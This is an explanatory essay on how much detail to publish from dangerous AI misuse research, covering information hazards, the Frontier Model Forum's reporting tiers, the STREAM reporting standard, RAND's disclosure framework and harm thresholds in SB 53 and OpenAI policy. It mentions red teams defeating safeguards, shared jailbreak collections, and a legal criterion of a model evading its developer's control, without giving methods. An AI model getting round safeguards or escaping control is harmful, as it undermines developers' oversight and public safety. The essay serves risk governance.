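# How much to publish about dangerous AI research: scaling disclosure to the severity of possible harm

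## What can go wrong when dangerous research is published?

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. A study of how a virus escapes a vaccine can help a company design a better vaccine or help someone build a weapon. Research into the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) has the same problem. To find out whether an AI model could help a criminal, researchers must work out what the criminal would do, and publishing the answer may help real criminals. One response is graded disclosure, in which researchers release less detail, and to fewer people, the more harm a finding could enable. Governments have long graded their secrets this way, biologists and computer security specialists have their own schemes, and AI developers have begun to adopt the idea.

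A case from biology shows how hard it is to sort findings into safe and dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse numbers published a paper on a modified version of mousepox, a relative of smallpox, that killed even vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts the dispute that followed. Some critics thought the paper could only endanger the public. Other experts thought it helped the security field by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates information that can only do harm from information that anyone may safely have.

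### Threat models, evaluations and uplift

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state at least the type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI capability that would help. Its sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle. This is only an outline, but a fully specified threat model spells out every step, which makes it much like a plan for causing the harm.

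Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to check threat models against their products. These evaluations test whether an AI model can help cause serious harm. Some are fixed sets of questions, known as benchmarks. In red-teaming, testers actively try to draw harmful help out of the model. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, often assigning them to groups at random. Developers publish the results in the report that accompanies a new model and rely on them when arguing that the model is safe enough to release. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warned that such tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

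An uplift study measures what a model adds, and its publisher has to ask how much the study itself adds to what a malicious actor could already do. This is the marginal uplift of a disclosure, and it may be close to zero if the same facts are in any textbook. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, where one piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to give away.

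The risk of publishing a finding also depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the only plausible misusers are a few highly skilled groups, sharing an easily discovered fact adds little risk, since they probably know it or soon will. But if there are many unskilled misusers, publishing the same fact may remove an obstacle that most of them would never overcome alone.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued several dozen kinds, including film spoilers and blackmail. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his typology provides terms for discussing the risks but does not settle how much to publish. Three of his kinds matter most for research on misuse.

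A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable reader can fill those in. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one already public. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of possible methods to search through, and experts shorten that search when they publicly discuss which method worries them most.

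There is some historical evidence for attention hazards. Lewis and colleagues report that when states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism likewise prompted al-Qaeda to start one. These claims about motive come from later accounts, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, expressing concern caused harm even without any technical content.

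In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a paper about AI-generated video, audio, images and text, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) add the product hazard, which is software that people can use for harm without modifying it. They also match each hazard to the people it helps. Finished products help people with little skill or only a weak motive, data helps groups with some technical ability but no first-rate researchers, and attention helps people who had not realised that the technology could serve them.

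Published research leads to harm only after someone notices the capability, turns it into something usable, and finds it worth the continued effort. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that convincing synthetic faces had been possible for well over a year before websites let anyone produce one without technical knowledge. They compare the process to a ratchet, because wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. The absence of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence of safety. Misuse may be years away, or it may start as soon as a website makes the capability easy to use.

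Silence also carries risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The remedies for different hazards can also conflict. Researchers who keep quiet about voice-cloning fraud avoid advertising it to fraudsters, but telephone companies may not act against faked caller numbers unless the public is concerned.

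The term "information hazard" has since entered official rules. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes information hazards among the "significant negative societal consequences" that can bring an experiment under its restrictions.

### A ladder of detail

Authors can describe one finding at many levels of detail. Six cover most cases, and a harmless invented evaluation shows how they differ.

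Suppose the organisers of a giant-pumpkin show worry that AI models will help people pass off bought pumpkins as home-grown. They recruit 100 people who have never grown a giant pumpkin and ask each to get a bought one past the judges. Everyone has a search engine, and half also have an AI model. Ten of the 50 people without the model succeed, compared with 25 of the 50 with it, so the model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points.

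| Rung | What the organisers reveal | In the pumpkin evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a concern exists | AI models might help people cheat at vegetable shows |
| 2 | The general domain | The worry is about a pumpkin's origin, not its weight |
| 3 | The headline result | Half succeeded with the model, a fifth without it |
| 4 | The full threat pathway | Who would cheat, where they would buy, what story they would tell and which check the judges tend to skip |
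| 5 | The methods | How the organisers ran and scored the test, including the requests that got the model to help |
| 6 | The working data or code | The successful conversations and a fake growing diary, ready to hand in |

The first three rungs mainly create idea and attention hazards. Someone who wants to cheat and reads the headline result learns that the trick is worth trying and that a model helps, but still has to work out how to do it. From the fourth rung up, the hazards are mostly data hazards. The fake diary is also a small product hazard, because someone can use it without understanding how it works.

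The order is a rule of thumb. The scoring method of a routine test may be safe to publish, while a headline naming the one model that will help could be more harmful than pages of statistics. Methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system, rather than just testing it, could be sensitive to share, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The hazard may also lie in a single detail. Anyone could guess most of the pumpkin pathway, except perhaps the check that the judges skip. The organisers could redact that detail and publish the rest of the fourth rung.

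### Content, timing and audience

The ladder deals only with content. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate three decisions about publishing any piece of work: what to release, when to release it, and to whom. Their companion paper lists options for each. A publisher can release everything at once, set a release date, reconsider every two months, wait for an outside event such as another group announcing the same result, or release stronger versions in stages. The audience can be the public, applicants approved one by one, people who have passed an audit, or an informal circle of research groups.

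The pumpkin organisers could therefore tell their own judges everything today, give the methods to other shows that ask, publish the headline result this month, and publish the full pathway once the judges have closed the gap. That arrangement doesn't fit at any single point on a scale from "publish" to "suppress". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses such a scale, from full publication to non-disclosure. It is a fair summary of how restrictive a decision is overall, but it doesn't show how the decision restricts disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels: public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. The second level limits content, the third limits the audience and the fourth postpones the date. A publisher might well want all three restrictions for the same document.

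Debate about publishing dangerous research tends to go badly when people treat the choice as all or nothing. In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious use. Some researchers supported the decision, while prominent critics called it futile or a bid for publicity. But researchers were already selective about what they published, as Whittlestone and Ovadya point out. Few laboratories always published systems that others could run, and many papers left out the models, data or code needed to replicate the work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that this practice is not a reason to restrict publication further.

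### What publication gives

Any restriction on publication has drawbacks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of assessing the risks of some AI research before publication, but also stressed that there are well-recognised reasons to favour openness. For research on misuse, there are four main reasons.

Publication allows replication, in which another team repeats the work to see whether the result holds. This usually requires the methods and often the data, the top two rungs of the ladder. In practice, such checks seem to be uncommon. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample was small and coded by one person, and the statistics are compatible with a true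 rate as high as about 28%. Even so, the result suggests that publishing research does not ensure that anyone checks it.

Publishing also exposes the work to outside criticism. McCaslin and colleagues complain that AI developers often leave basic facts about their tests out of their reports. For its o3 model, OpenAI took a published set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols and made them open-ended. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can interpret the score only if the developer documents the change. McCaslin and colleagues also cite a warning from the drug industry, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A developer that tests its own product has a similar interest in reassuring results.

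The third benefit is that publication warns defenders. The mousepox paper alerted vaccine researchers to a weakness they might otherwise have missed, and published evaluations can give governments and companies time to prepare safeguards before a capability spreads. A private message may work as well if the defenders are few and known, but it will not if nobody knows who they are or if the fix depends on thousands of separate organisations.

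Finally, publication gives legislators and voters evidence to judge whether a rule is too strict or too lax. McCaslin and colleagues see a danger in both excessive and insufficient caution. A headline result, an outline of the threat model and an honest account of the study's limits provide much of that evidence, and legislators rarely need the working code. Withholding the most detailed material therefore does the most harm to replication and technical criticism, which are also needed to make a headline result believable.

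Whether that drawback is acceptable depends largely on severity, meaning how much harm a finding could enable if misused, regardless of how likely misuse is. Lewis and colleagues compare mousepox with the discovery of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. They judged the worst case for the toxin to be a new weapon of terror and thought the balance might favour at least limited disclosure. The worst case for mousepox was a deliberate release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, a threat to civilisation, so the reasons for disclosure had to be stronger. The general idea is that publications should give less detail as severity rises, because a single misuse of a grave enough finding could outweigh all the benefits of publishing it. The pumpkin organisers could publish all six rungs with little risk beyond a few undeserved prizes, while a laboratory whose finding might help someone start an epidemic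 would stop at a much lower rung. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a three-tier scheme from an association of AI developers, applies this idea even to trusted experts, who would mostly not receive fully specified threat models of the largest harms.

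## How does the AI industry's three-tier reporting scheme work?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum published its reporting tiers for evaluations of models' biological capabilities. The document has no named authors. The Forum based it on discussions among experts and described it as its member firms' preliminary thinking, so the guidelines come from the companies whose test results they cover.

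The Forum wants firms to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create information or attention hazards. In practice, it accepts "minimal" hazards in the public tier because other scientists can learn from what firms publish. Without this exception, the rule would forbid almost any public report, since even a headline result can attract the wrong person's attention.

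### The tiers

| Tier | Who may see the information | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
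| Private disclosure | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer, and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

*\* The tier may change with the result of the evaluation.*

The public tier covers roughly the first three rungs of the ladder of detail, plus an outline of the methods. A firm reporting a benchmark would give the model's accuracy, a general risk level before and after safeguards, and one sample question with any hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. If people took part in the study, the firm would describe their expertise in biology and their experience with the model.

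Trusted networks receive most of what another specialist would need to criticise the work. Uplift studies are the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people, but the Forum is particularly cautious about them and says their detailed methods should go to trusted networks or stay private. The public therefore sees the least detail about how the most important evidence was produced.

Firms have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold information in the private tier. The Forum cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as reasons for withholding the data that improved a model's performance on a biology benchmark. An outsider can't tell which of these reasons led a firm to withhold something. The tier is somewhat flexible. The Forum notes that firms may want to announce that they left certain material, such as virology, out of the training data, and that evaluators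 may sometimes benefit from sharing private test sets with a trusted network.

### Severity inside the trusted network

Under the Forum's scheme, even members of a trusted network receive less detail about a threat model when the threat is more severe. Fully specified models of "very high-magnitude" threats should stay mostly private.

Suppose a developer has worked out two complete pathways to harm, one that could injure a few people and one that could start a pandemic. Both are fully specified threat models, so the type of information is the same. The developer could show trusted experts every step of the first pathway but would give most of them only an outline of the second, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely and a leak of the pandemic pathway would do far more damage.

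The Forum does not define "very high-magnitude" or say who decides when a threat qualifies, so the firm decides. The rule also does not include likelihood, so a firm could withhold a very grave threat model even if it thought misuse was unlikely.

The rule also makes errors harder to find. A firm's threat model determines what it tests. If the firm believes that laboratory technique is the main obstacle for an attacker, it will test whether its AI model teaches it. If the main obstacle is something else, the results may be reassuring without measuring the relevant risk. Outside experts could spot the mistake in a full threat model, but most of them would not be shown one for the gravest threats.

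### When the result changes the tier

The Forum marks eight of its 18 categories as dependent on the result. Its footnotes give firms similar freedom over the sub-field of biology and the participants' backgrounds. Firms need this flexibility because the same kind of fact can be harmless after one test and dangerous after another. The model's name, for example, is routine information if the model gave no useful help, but not if it gave expert help and its safeguards failed.

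For example, in a hypothetical evaluation, a developer recruits 80 volunteers who have never worked in a laboratory and asks them to complete a harmless procedure that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the new model. Of the 40 without the model, 11 succeed. Meanwhile, a red team tries to get around the model's safeguards.

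Here are three possible outcomes. In the first, 12 of the 40 people with the model succeed, and the developer concludes that the model has no concerning ability. In the second, 26 of the 40 succeed, and the developer concludes that the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that its safety policy treats as dangerous. In the third, 12 of the 40 succeed, but the red team finds a reliable way to defeat the safeguards.

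| Information | No concerning ability | Threshold crossed | Exploitable vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Public, including both success rates | Overall risk level public; success rates possibly restricted | Nothing public that points to the flaw until the developer fixes it |
| Name of the model | Public | Public, unless it would significantly raise the risk | Restricted if the flaw could significantly raise the risk |
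| Sample task | Public, without hazardous detail | Restricted if it reveals dangerous help | Restricted if it reveals the flaw |
| Detailed methods | Trusted network, though some experts would publish more | Trusted network or private | Trusted network, without the method that defeated the safeguards |
| Full threat model | Trusted network, or mostly private if very severe | Trusted network, or mostly private if very severe | Trusted network, or mostly private if very severe |
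| The flaw itself | None found | None found | Developer, deployer, evaluator or security agencies that need to act on it |

If the model crosses the threshold, the developer might tell the public only that the risk is "high". Legislators would then know that there is a problem but not that the model more than doubled the success rate. Readers who know the scheme might also infer from an unusually short report that the risk is high, but this reveals little if the developer has already published the risk level.

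The Forum allows wider sharing of the vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. Until then, a trusted network may learn that someone can exploit a model, but not which model or how. The time limit prevents permanent secrecy, but the flaw may be just as useful to an attacker after 12 months if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot repair the copies on other people's computers.

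The guidelines also conflict over whether to name a vulnerable model that is already available to the public. The Forum advises naming it in one passage, despite the hazard, so that outside security experts can help. In another, it advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability if this could significantly increase biological risk.

### Why claims of inability need more openness

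When a developer finds no dangerous capability in a model, it may use the result as evidence that the model is safe to release. The Forum calls this an "inability safety claim". Some of its experts argue that developers making such a claim should disclose more in every category. They reason that there is less to hide when the evaluator has found no dangerous capability, and that outsiders need the detail to review the claim.

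The invented study shows why a reassuring result needs close checking. Its nearly equal success rates, 12 in 40 and 11 in 40, don't rule out substantial help from the model. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to about 22 points in favour of the model. Readers would also need to know whether the safeguards were switched on, whether the volunteers had time to learn to use the model, and whether the harmless procedure was a fair substitute for the dangerous one, because a problem with any of these could produce a low score from a capable model.

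A developer that overestimates its model's abilities may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a useful product, while one that underestimates them may release something dangerous. Developers also benefit from reassuring results, so it makes sense to scrutinize those results more closely than findings of danger.

However, when a model fails a test, the result is safer to publish, but the test materials may still be dangerous. A detailed threat model could help a human attacker, and questions that this year's model couldn't answer might show someone what to ask next year's. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for statistics, test conditions and the effort that went into testing than for hazardous questions and attack pathways.

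### The dispute over enhancements

The clearest disagreement within the Forum is over model enhancements, also known as elicitation. Testers often try to find the upper limit of a model's ability by giving it tools, training it further on relevant examples (fine-tuning), or adding software that guides it through a long task (scaffolding). McCaslin and colleagues, whose standard for reporting such tests is called STREAM, cite research in which single techniques of this kind raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

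Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their enhancements. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing, and other researchers cannot reproduce the result. The objection is that the same information may draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help malicious actors bring them out. Under its precautionary rule, the Forum restricts information when experts disagree, so it put enhancements in the trusted-network tier.

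As a partial compromise, the Forum suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours it spent enhancing the model, or a general principle such as the use of tools, and keep the details restricted. This would help readers, but hours are a poor measure of skill. A week of work by an experienced team may reveal more than a month by a team that doesn't know the subject. The Forum's table is also somewhat confusing because it lists "high-level" enhancements under trusted networks, while a footnote suggests that high-level descriptions might be suitable for the public.

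### STREAM starts from what readers need

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues asked what an outsider would need to judge a developer's evidence, whereas the Forum had asked what was safe to share. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and produced 28 reporting criteria for chemistry and biology benchmarks. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and no points otherwise.

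The criteria cover:

- the threat that the test concerns;
- how the evaluators built and scored the test;
- how they drew out the model's abilities;
- how well the model performed;
- how people or other comparison groups performed;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if readers had enough information to see its faults. The first version also leaves out detailed rules for red-teaming and uplift studies, even though uplift studies are the type of evaluation the Forum is most cautious about.

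Many of these details carry little obvious hazard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a test that asks models to solve problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as its earlier o1. When the test's designers later used their recommended version, which requires a model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement, and a reader could learn this without seeing any dangerous questions.

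The two approaches have much in common. Both allow firms to redact a sample question. The sample by McCaslin and colleagues omits the sensitive passages but shows their approximate lengths, so the reader can see how much detail a good answer requires. They also ask for only an outline of a threat model, which is much less detailed than the fully specified version that the Forum would restrict.

They differ most over enhancements. McCaslin and colleagues want at least a public list of the methods, and give full marks only for a detailed account that includes the limits on computing time and, if possible, examples of the instructions testers gave the model. The Forum would send most of that detail to trusted networks.

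The Forum also restricts detailed interpretation of the risk, while McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain publicly which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. In one of their examples, a developer decides before testing that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. Readers can then see that the developer did not choose a convenient threshold after learning the score.

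The most useful difference between the Forum's scheme and STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is how they treat material that a developer withholds. STREAM does not penalise a developer for omitting details for safety reasons if the developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. The Forum lets firms share details with trusted networks but does not ask anyone there to tell the public what they found. STREAM's independent statement gives readers who cannot see the evidence some reason to believe it, whereas the Forum's scheme only controls who sees it. A firm could combine the two by following the tiers and adding an independent statement whenever it restricts something.

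### Later schemes and a missing cyber version

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which lists documents up to the end of July 2026, includes no later version of the tiers and no equivalent for cybersecurity. The closest document is the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which covers capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. It acknowledges that developers' results are difficult to compare because they enhance models in different ways before testing their hacking ability. Public information about these enhancements would make the results easier to compare.

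Other groups have proposed graded schemes with different defaults. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, distinguishes the public, trusted actors and developers, much as the Forum does. But the ministry tells evaluators to maximise transparency by default and then decide what to withhold. It says that if a dataset is too dangerous to publish, they should still explain how they created and checked it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants also favoured sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others, and less sensitive, than its exact numbers.

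One weakness in the Forum's scheme is that firms sort their own material. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, addresses this with a confidential panel that would check whether restricted material was really sensitive and could overrule the authors. The public would still receive a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers had examined.

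### Do the member firms follow the tiers?

The evidence does not settle this. Reed and colleagues examined the companies' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between April and June 2025, soon after the Forum published its guidelines. They graded the reports against STREAM rather than the tiers, but two of their findings are relevant.

None of the three reports contained a sample question from a biology or chemistry benchmark. The Forum recommends publishing one, with redactions if necessary, so all three firms were less open on this point than their own association advised. The reports also lacked full details of how testers had enhanced the models. This omission is consistent with the tiers, but the firms could have left out the same details without following them. Three reports from one spring provide little evidence about practice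 in late 2026.

Developers' biological evaluations remain difficult to compare. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that developers still used different methods, comparison groups and formats. It recommended a standard format for reporting uplift. The tiers were not meant to provide one, since they sort information by audience and do not specify how to present it.

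Somewhat more evidence is available about the trusted network. In the same month as the tiers, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The network was still much narrower than the one the tiers describe. The pilot covered the six member companies, and the Forum was only exploring how to share information with governments.

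The agreement also fits awkwardly with the private tier. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines reserve specific vulnerabilities for people who need them to make decisions, yet its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. This may be reasonable, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and each developer then needs it to fix its own model. But it shows that firms have to decide who needs to know about a flaw, and that the tiers allow them to interpret this fairly broadly.

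The Forum credits this sharing with concrete improvements to safety and security, but it has published no examples that outsiders could check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. Some secrecy about ways to defeat safeguards is unavoidable, but the Forum could still publish how many reports its members exchanged, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took, since none of those figures would help an attacker.

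## How can the severity of a finding be judged before it is published?

The Frontier Model Forum leaves firms to decide which threats are "very high-magnitude", usually before any outsider has seen the finding. The decision is easier to make, and easier for others to dispute, if assessors break it into parts.

### What assessors need to estimate

The first part is magnitude, the harm that one successful misuse could do. Assessors can measure it in deaths, injuries or money. They should use the worst case they find credible, since almost any discovery could lead to disaster in some imaginable case.

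The harm also depends on defences, which help only if the people who need them can get them in time. A flaw that one company can repair overnight is less serious than the same flaw in equipment that thousands of owners would have to replace by hand.

Some harms can be undone, as when a bank refunds stolen money, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Publication can't be undone either, whereas a laboratory that withholds a method can still release it later. Waiting is therefore often sensible when assessors expect to learn more soon and no defender needs the details yet.

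Magnitude, defences and reversibility together determine severity. The remaining factors mostly affect how likely publication is to lead to misuse. One is marginal uplift, which depends heavily on what is already public. Assessors should check how easily someone could find and combine the public facts, because a paper that gathers 20 scattered facts into a working plan may help an attacker a great deal even if none of the facts are new.

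The number of people who could use the information can matter even more. Suppose each person able to use a method has a 0.1% chance of misusing it, independently of the others. If 20 people have the skill to use it, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 2%. If a clearer description lets 2,000 people use it, the chance is about 86%.

### Why severity and probability need separate scores

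Multiplying severity by probability gives the expected harm, but the product alone doesn't show how severe the harm could be. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of 100 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 100 people. Few people would treat these as the same problem, because a country's hospitals can cope with 100 deaths, while an epidemic that killed a million could overwhelm them.

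Each estimate also relies on different evidence. Past epidemics, power cuts and thefts give assessors some idea of how bad a misuse could be. The probability of misuse depends on what unknown people want and can do, so it is usually much less certain. It can also change quickly, for instance when a new AI model gives beginners a skill they lacked. With separate scores, assessors can revise the probability without reassessing severity.

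Publication itself changes the probability, so the useful quantity is the difference that publication makes:

*added expected harm = (chance of misuse if published − chance of misuse if withheld) × harm from one misuse*

A finding can be very severe and still have a low added expected harm, because the likely attackers already know it.

### The Meselson Center's framework

The Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, studies biological threats and needed a way to decide what to publish from its own work. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe its procedure in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. The procedure covers hazards that come from information, and they warn that laboratories doing experiments would need to adapt it.

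They define an "information hazard of concern" as information that someone could misapply, with "no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat. The threat must have broad potential consequences for public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, military equipment or national security. This wording closely follows the US government's definition of dual-use research of concern. It excludes an idea that would need years of further work, even if the eventual weapon would be terrible. It gives no number of deaths, so assessors have to decide what "significant" and "broad" mean.

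The procedure begins with a ten-question form, which the lead researcher submits with the project proposal before the research starts. Filling it in usually takes less than 30 minutes. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. Researchers who answer "no" can skip the detailed questions about risk. Those who answer "yes" or "maybe" describe the information, the harm it could cause, who could exploit it and how severe the harm would be. They also propose ways to reduce the risk and explain how they plan to share the results. A separate part of the form covers benefits, including any that the public would lose if the work stayed secret and that are unrelated to the hazard.

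If the project goes ahead, the team completes a second form within eight weeks or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four questions are about likelihoods, which the team scores from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). Another six are about society's current ability to control exports, limit harm, and prevent, detect and trace misuse. Four of those six contribute to a consequence score, which runs from 1 (negligible impact) to 5 (catastrophic impact).

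The team averages each set of scores and converts the averages into "anchored" scores. These place the project on a five-by-five grid, and its position determines its risk group.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know them |
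| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

In the framework's example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls into the intermediate group. Its researchers could publish the headline result but not the top two rungs of the ladder of detail. The team fills in both forms again at the end of the project, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

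The Center's leaders make the final decision and also consider the written answers. For difficult cases, they can convene an advisory review board of internal and outside experts.

The framework is practical, and it makes researchers think about publication before they have results they are eager to publish. Its consequence score is less convincing because it relies on questions about detecting and preventing misuse that may be beyond the researchers' expertise, as Atanda and colleagues concede. They accept "I don't know" as an answer and expect the Center's leaders to examine these questions more closely.

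The likelihood scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Atanda and colleagues adapted it from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence standard for expressing probability, and merged the two lowest bands into a single score of 1, which covers any probability up to 20%. They warn that a grid can treat a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance alike, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore end up in the intermediate group beside threats of little concern. They recommend careful judgement for such cases, and perhaps a direct calculation of expected harm.

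### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

Software flaws have a standard severity score (CVSS), and governments classify secrets by the damage that disclosure would do. AI governance has no equivalent scale for publications, but some laws and company policies state how much harm counts as catastrophic or severe.

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced "frontier" AI models, in September 2025. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

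- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft analysed by the California State Assembly set the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators chose this number, and it does not mark a natural boundary between ordinary and catastrophic harm.

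OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, has figures close to those in SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm".

| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
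| *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 people killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

The last row comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It was still using the policy on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a new model, Astra, as the first to reach the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

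None of these definitions specifies what a researcher should publish. Under SB 53, a risk that meets the definition leads to more disclosure, because large developers must assess it and publish a summary of the assessment. The law lets them redact documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, whatever the size of the harm. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

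Companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities mainly determine how they protect their models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set such thresholds. A model that approaches a threshold may need stronger security or stricter safeguards, and its developer may have to stop releasing or developing it.

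Applying the same thresholds to publications would cause several problems. A single cut-off puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same class as a pandemic. Counting only single incidents would miss the harm that adds up when many people use a published method. If 100 criminals each used it to cause $20 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. SB 53's definition also seems to exclude cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's advice, which are a common subject of misuse research.

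The thresholds also measure uplift against the wrong baseline for judging a finding. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools available in 2021. SB 53 disregards information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. These baselines make sense for judging a model, because they stop a developer from excusing its product by pointing to equally dangerous rivals. But a publisher needs to know what an attacker can find today, including from AI models.

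OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track are closer to the factors that matter for publication. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a risk to be measurable is reasonable for a testing programme, but a publisher who required it would ignore some of the harms that are hardest to assess.

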